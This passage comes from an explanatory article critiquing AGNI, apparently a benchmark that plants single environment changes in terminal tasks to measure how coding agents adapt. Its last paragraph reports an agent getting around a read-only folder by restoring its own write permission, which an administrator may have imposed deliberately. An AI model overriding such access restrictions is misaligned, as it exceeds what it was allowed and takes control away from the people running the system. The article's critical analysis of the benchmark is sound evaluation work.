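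The test is harsher than ordinary use in that it deletes completed cases from the agent's memory by default. Leaving them in raised the average score by 9.4 points. The test also omits the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not show how it would do here, because ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, which makes it clear from the start that the rules are unknown.

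### Objections to the tests

Critics can reasonably object that AGNI's changes are artificial. Some are ordinary nuisances, such as a setting that stops Python's package installer from searching for packages. Others are less natural, such as a fake version of a standard command that won't start servers. GPT-5.5 rated 72 percent of the 345 changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but it had produced the changes itself.

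AGNI's selection of changes matters more for interpreting the results. It keeps only changes that defeat the original solution, so the adaptation gap measures the effect of a damaging change, not how often one occurs. If one task in 50 had a change like those from Endless Terminals, average success would fall by about 0.6 points instead of 30.7. AGNI also discards any change that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts, so the results probably understate the harm from the hardest changes. Other models used the altered component in 91 to 98 percent of their attempts, so the changes affect more than GPT-5.5.

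Fixed test scripts decide whether a task succeeded, so the fall from 84.1 to 53.4 percent does not depend on the language-model judge. The analysis of recognition and diagnosis does depend on the judge, which knew what had changed and whether the attempt had passed. This could have biased it toward finding a diagnosis in successful attempts, although its instructions required evidence from the attempt itself. The judge could also credit an agent only for what it wrote or did. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning switched off, so part of the difference between them may come from that setting.

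Each altered task contains a single change, present from the start, and the agent has at most 32 turns. A real software upgrade can change several things at once, and two changes can hide each other, as worn brakes and a weak motor did in the hospital robot. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that agents can reliably adapt to multiple changes, very long tasks or open-ended use.

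Their definition of success also leaves out whether the agent should have overcome the obstacle. In their example, an agent adapts to a read-only folder by restoring its own write permission. But on a company's server, an administrator may have made the folder read-only on purpose. An evaluator using AGNI for such a server should include some restrictions that the agent must respect, and count stopping to ask as the correct response.
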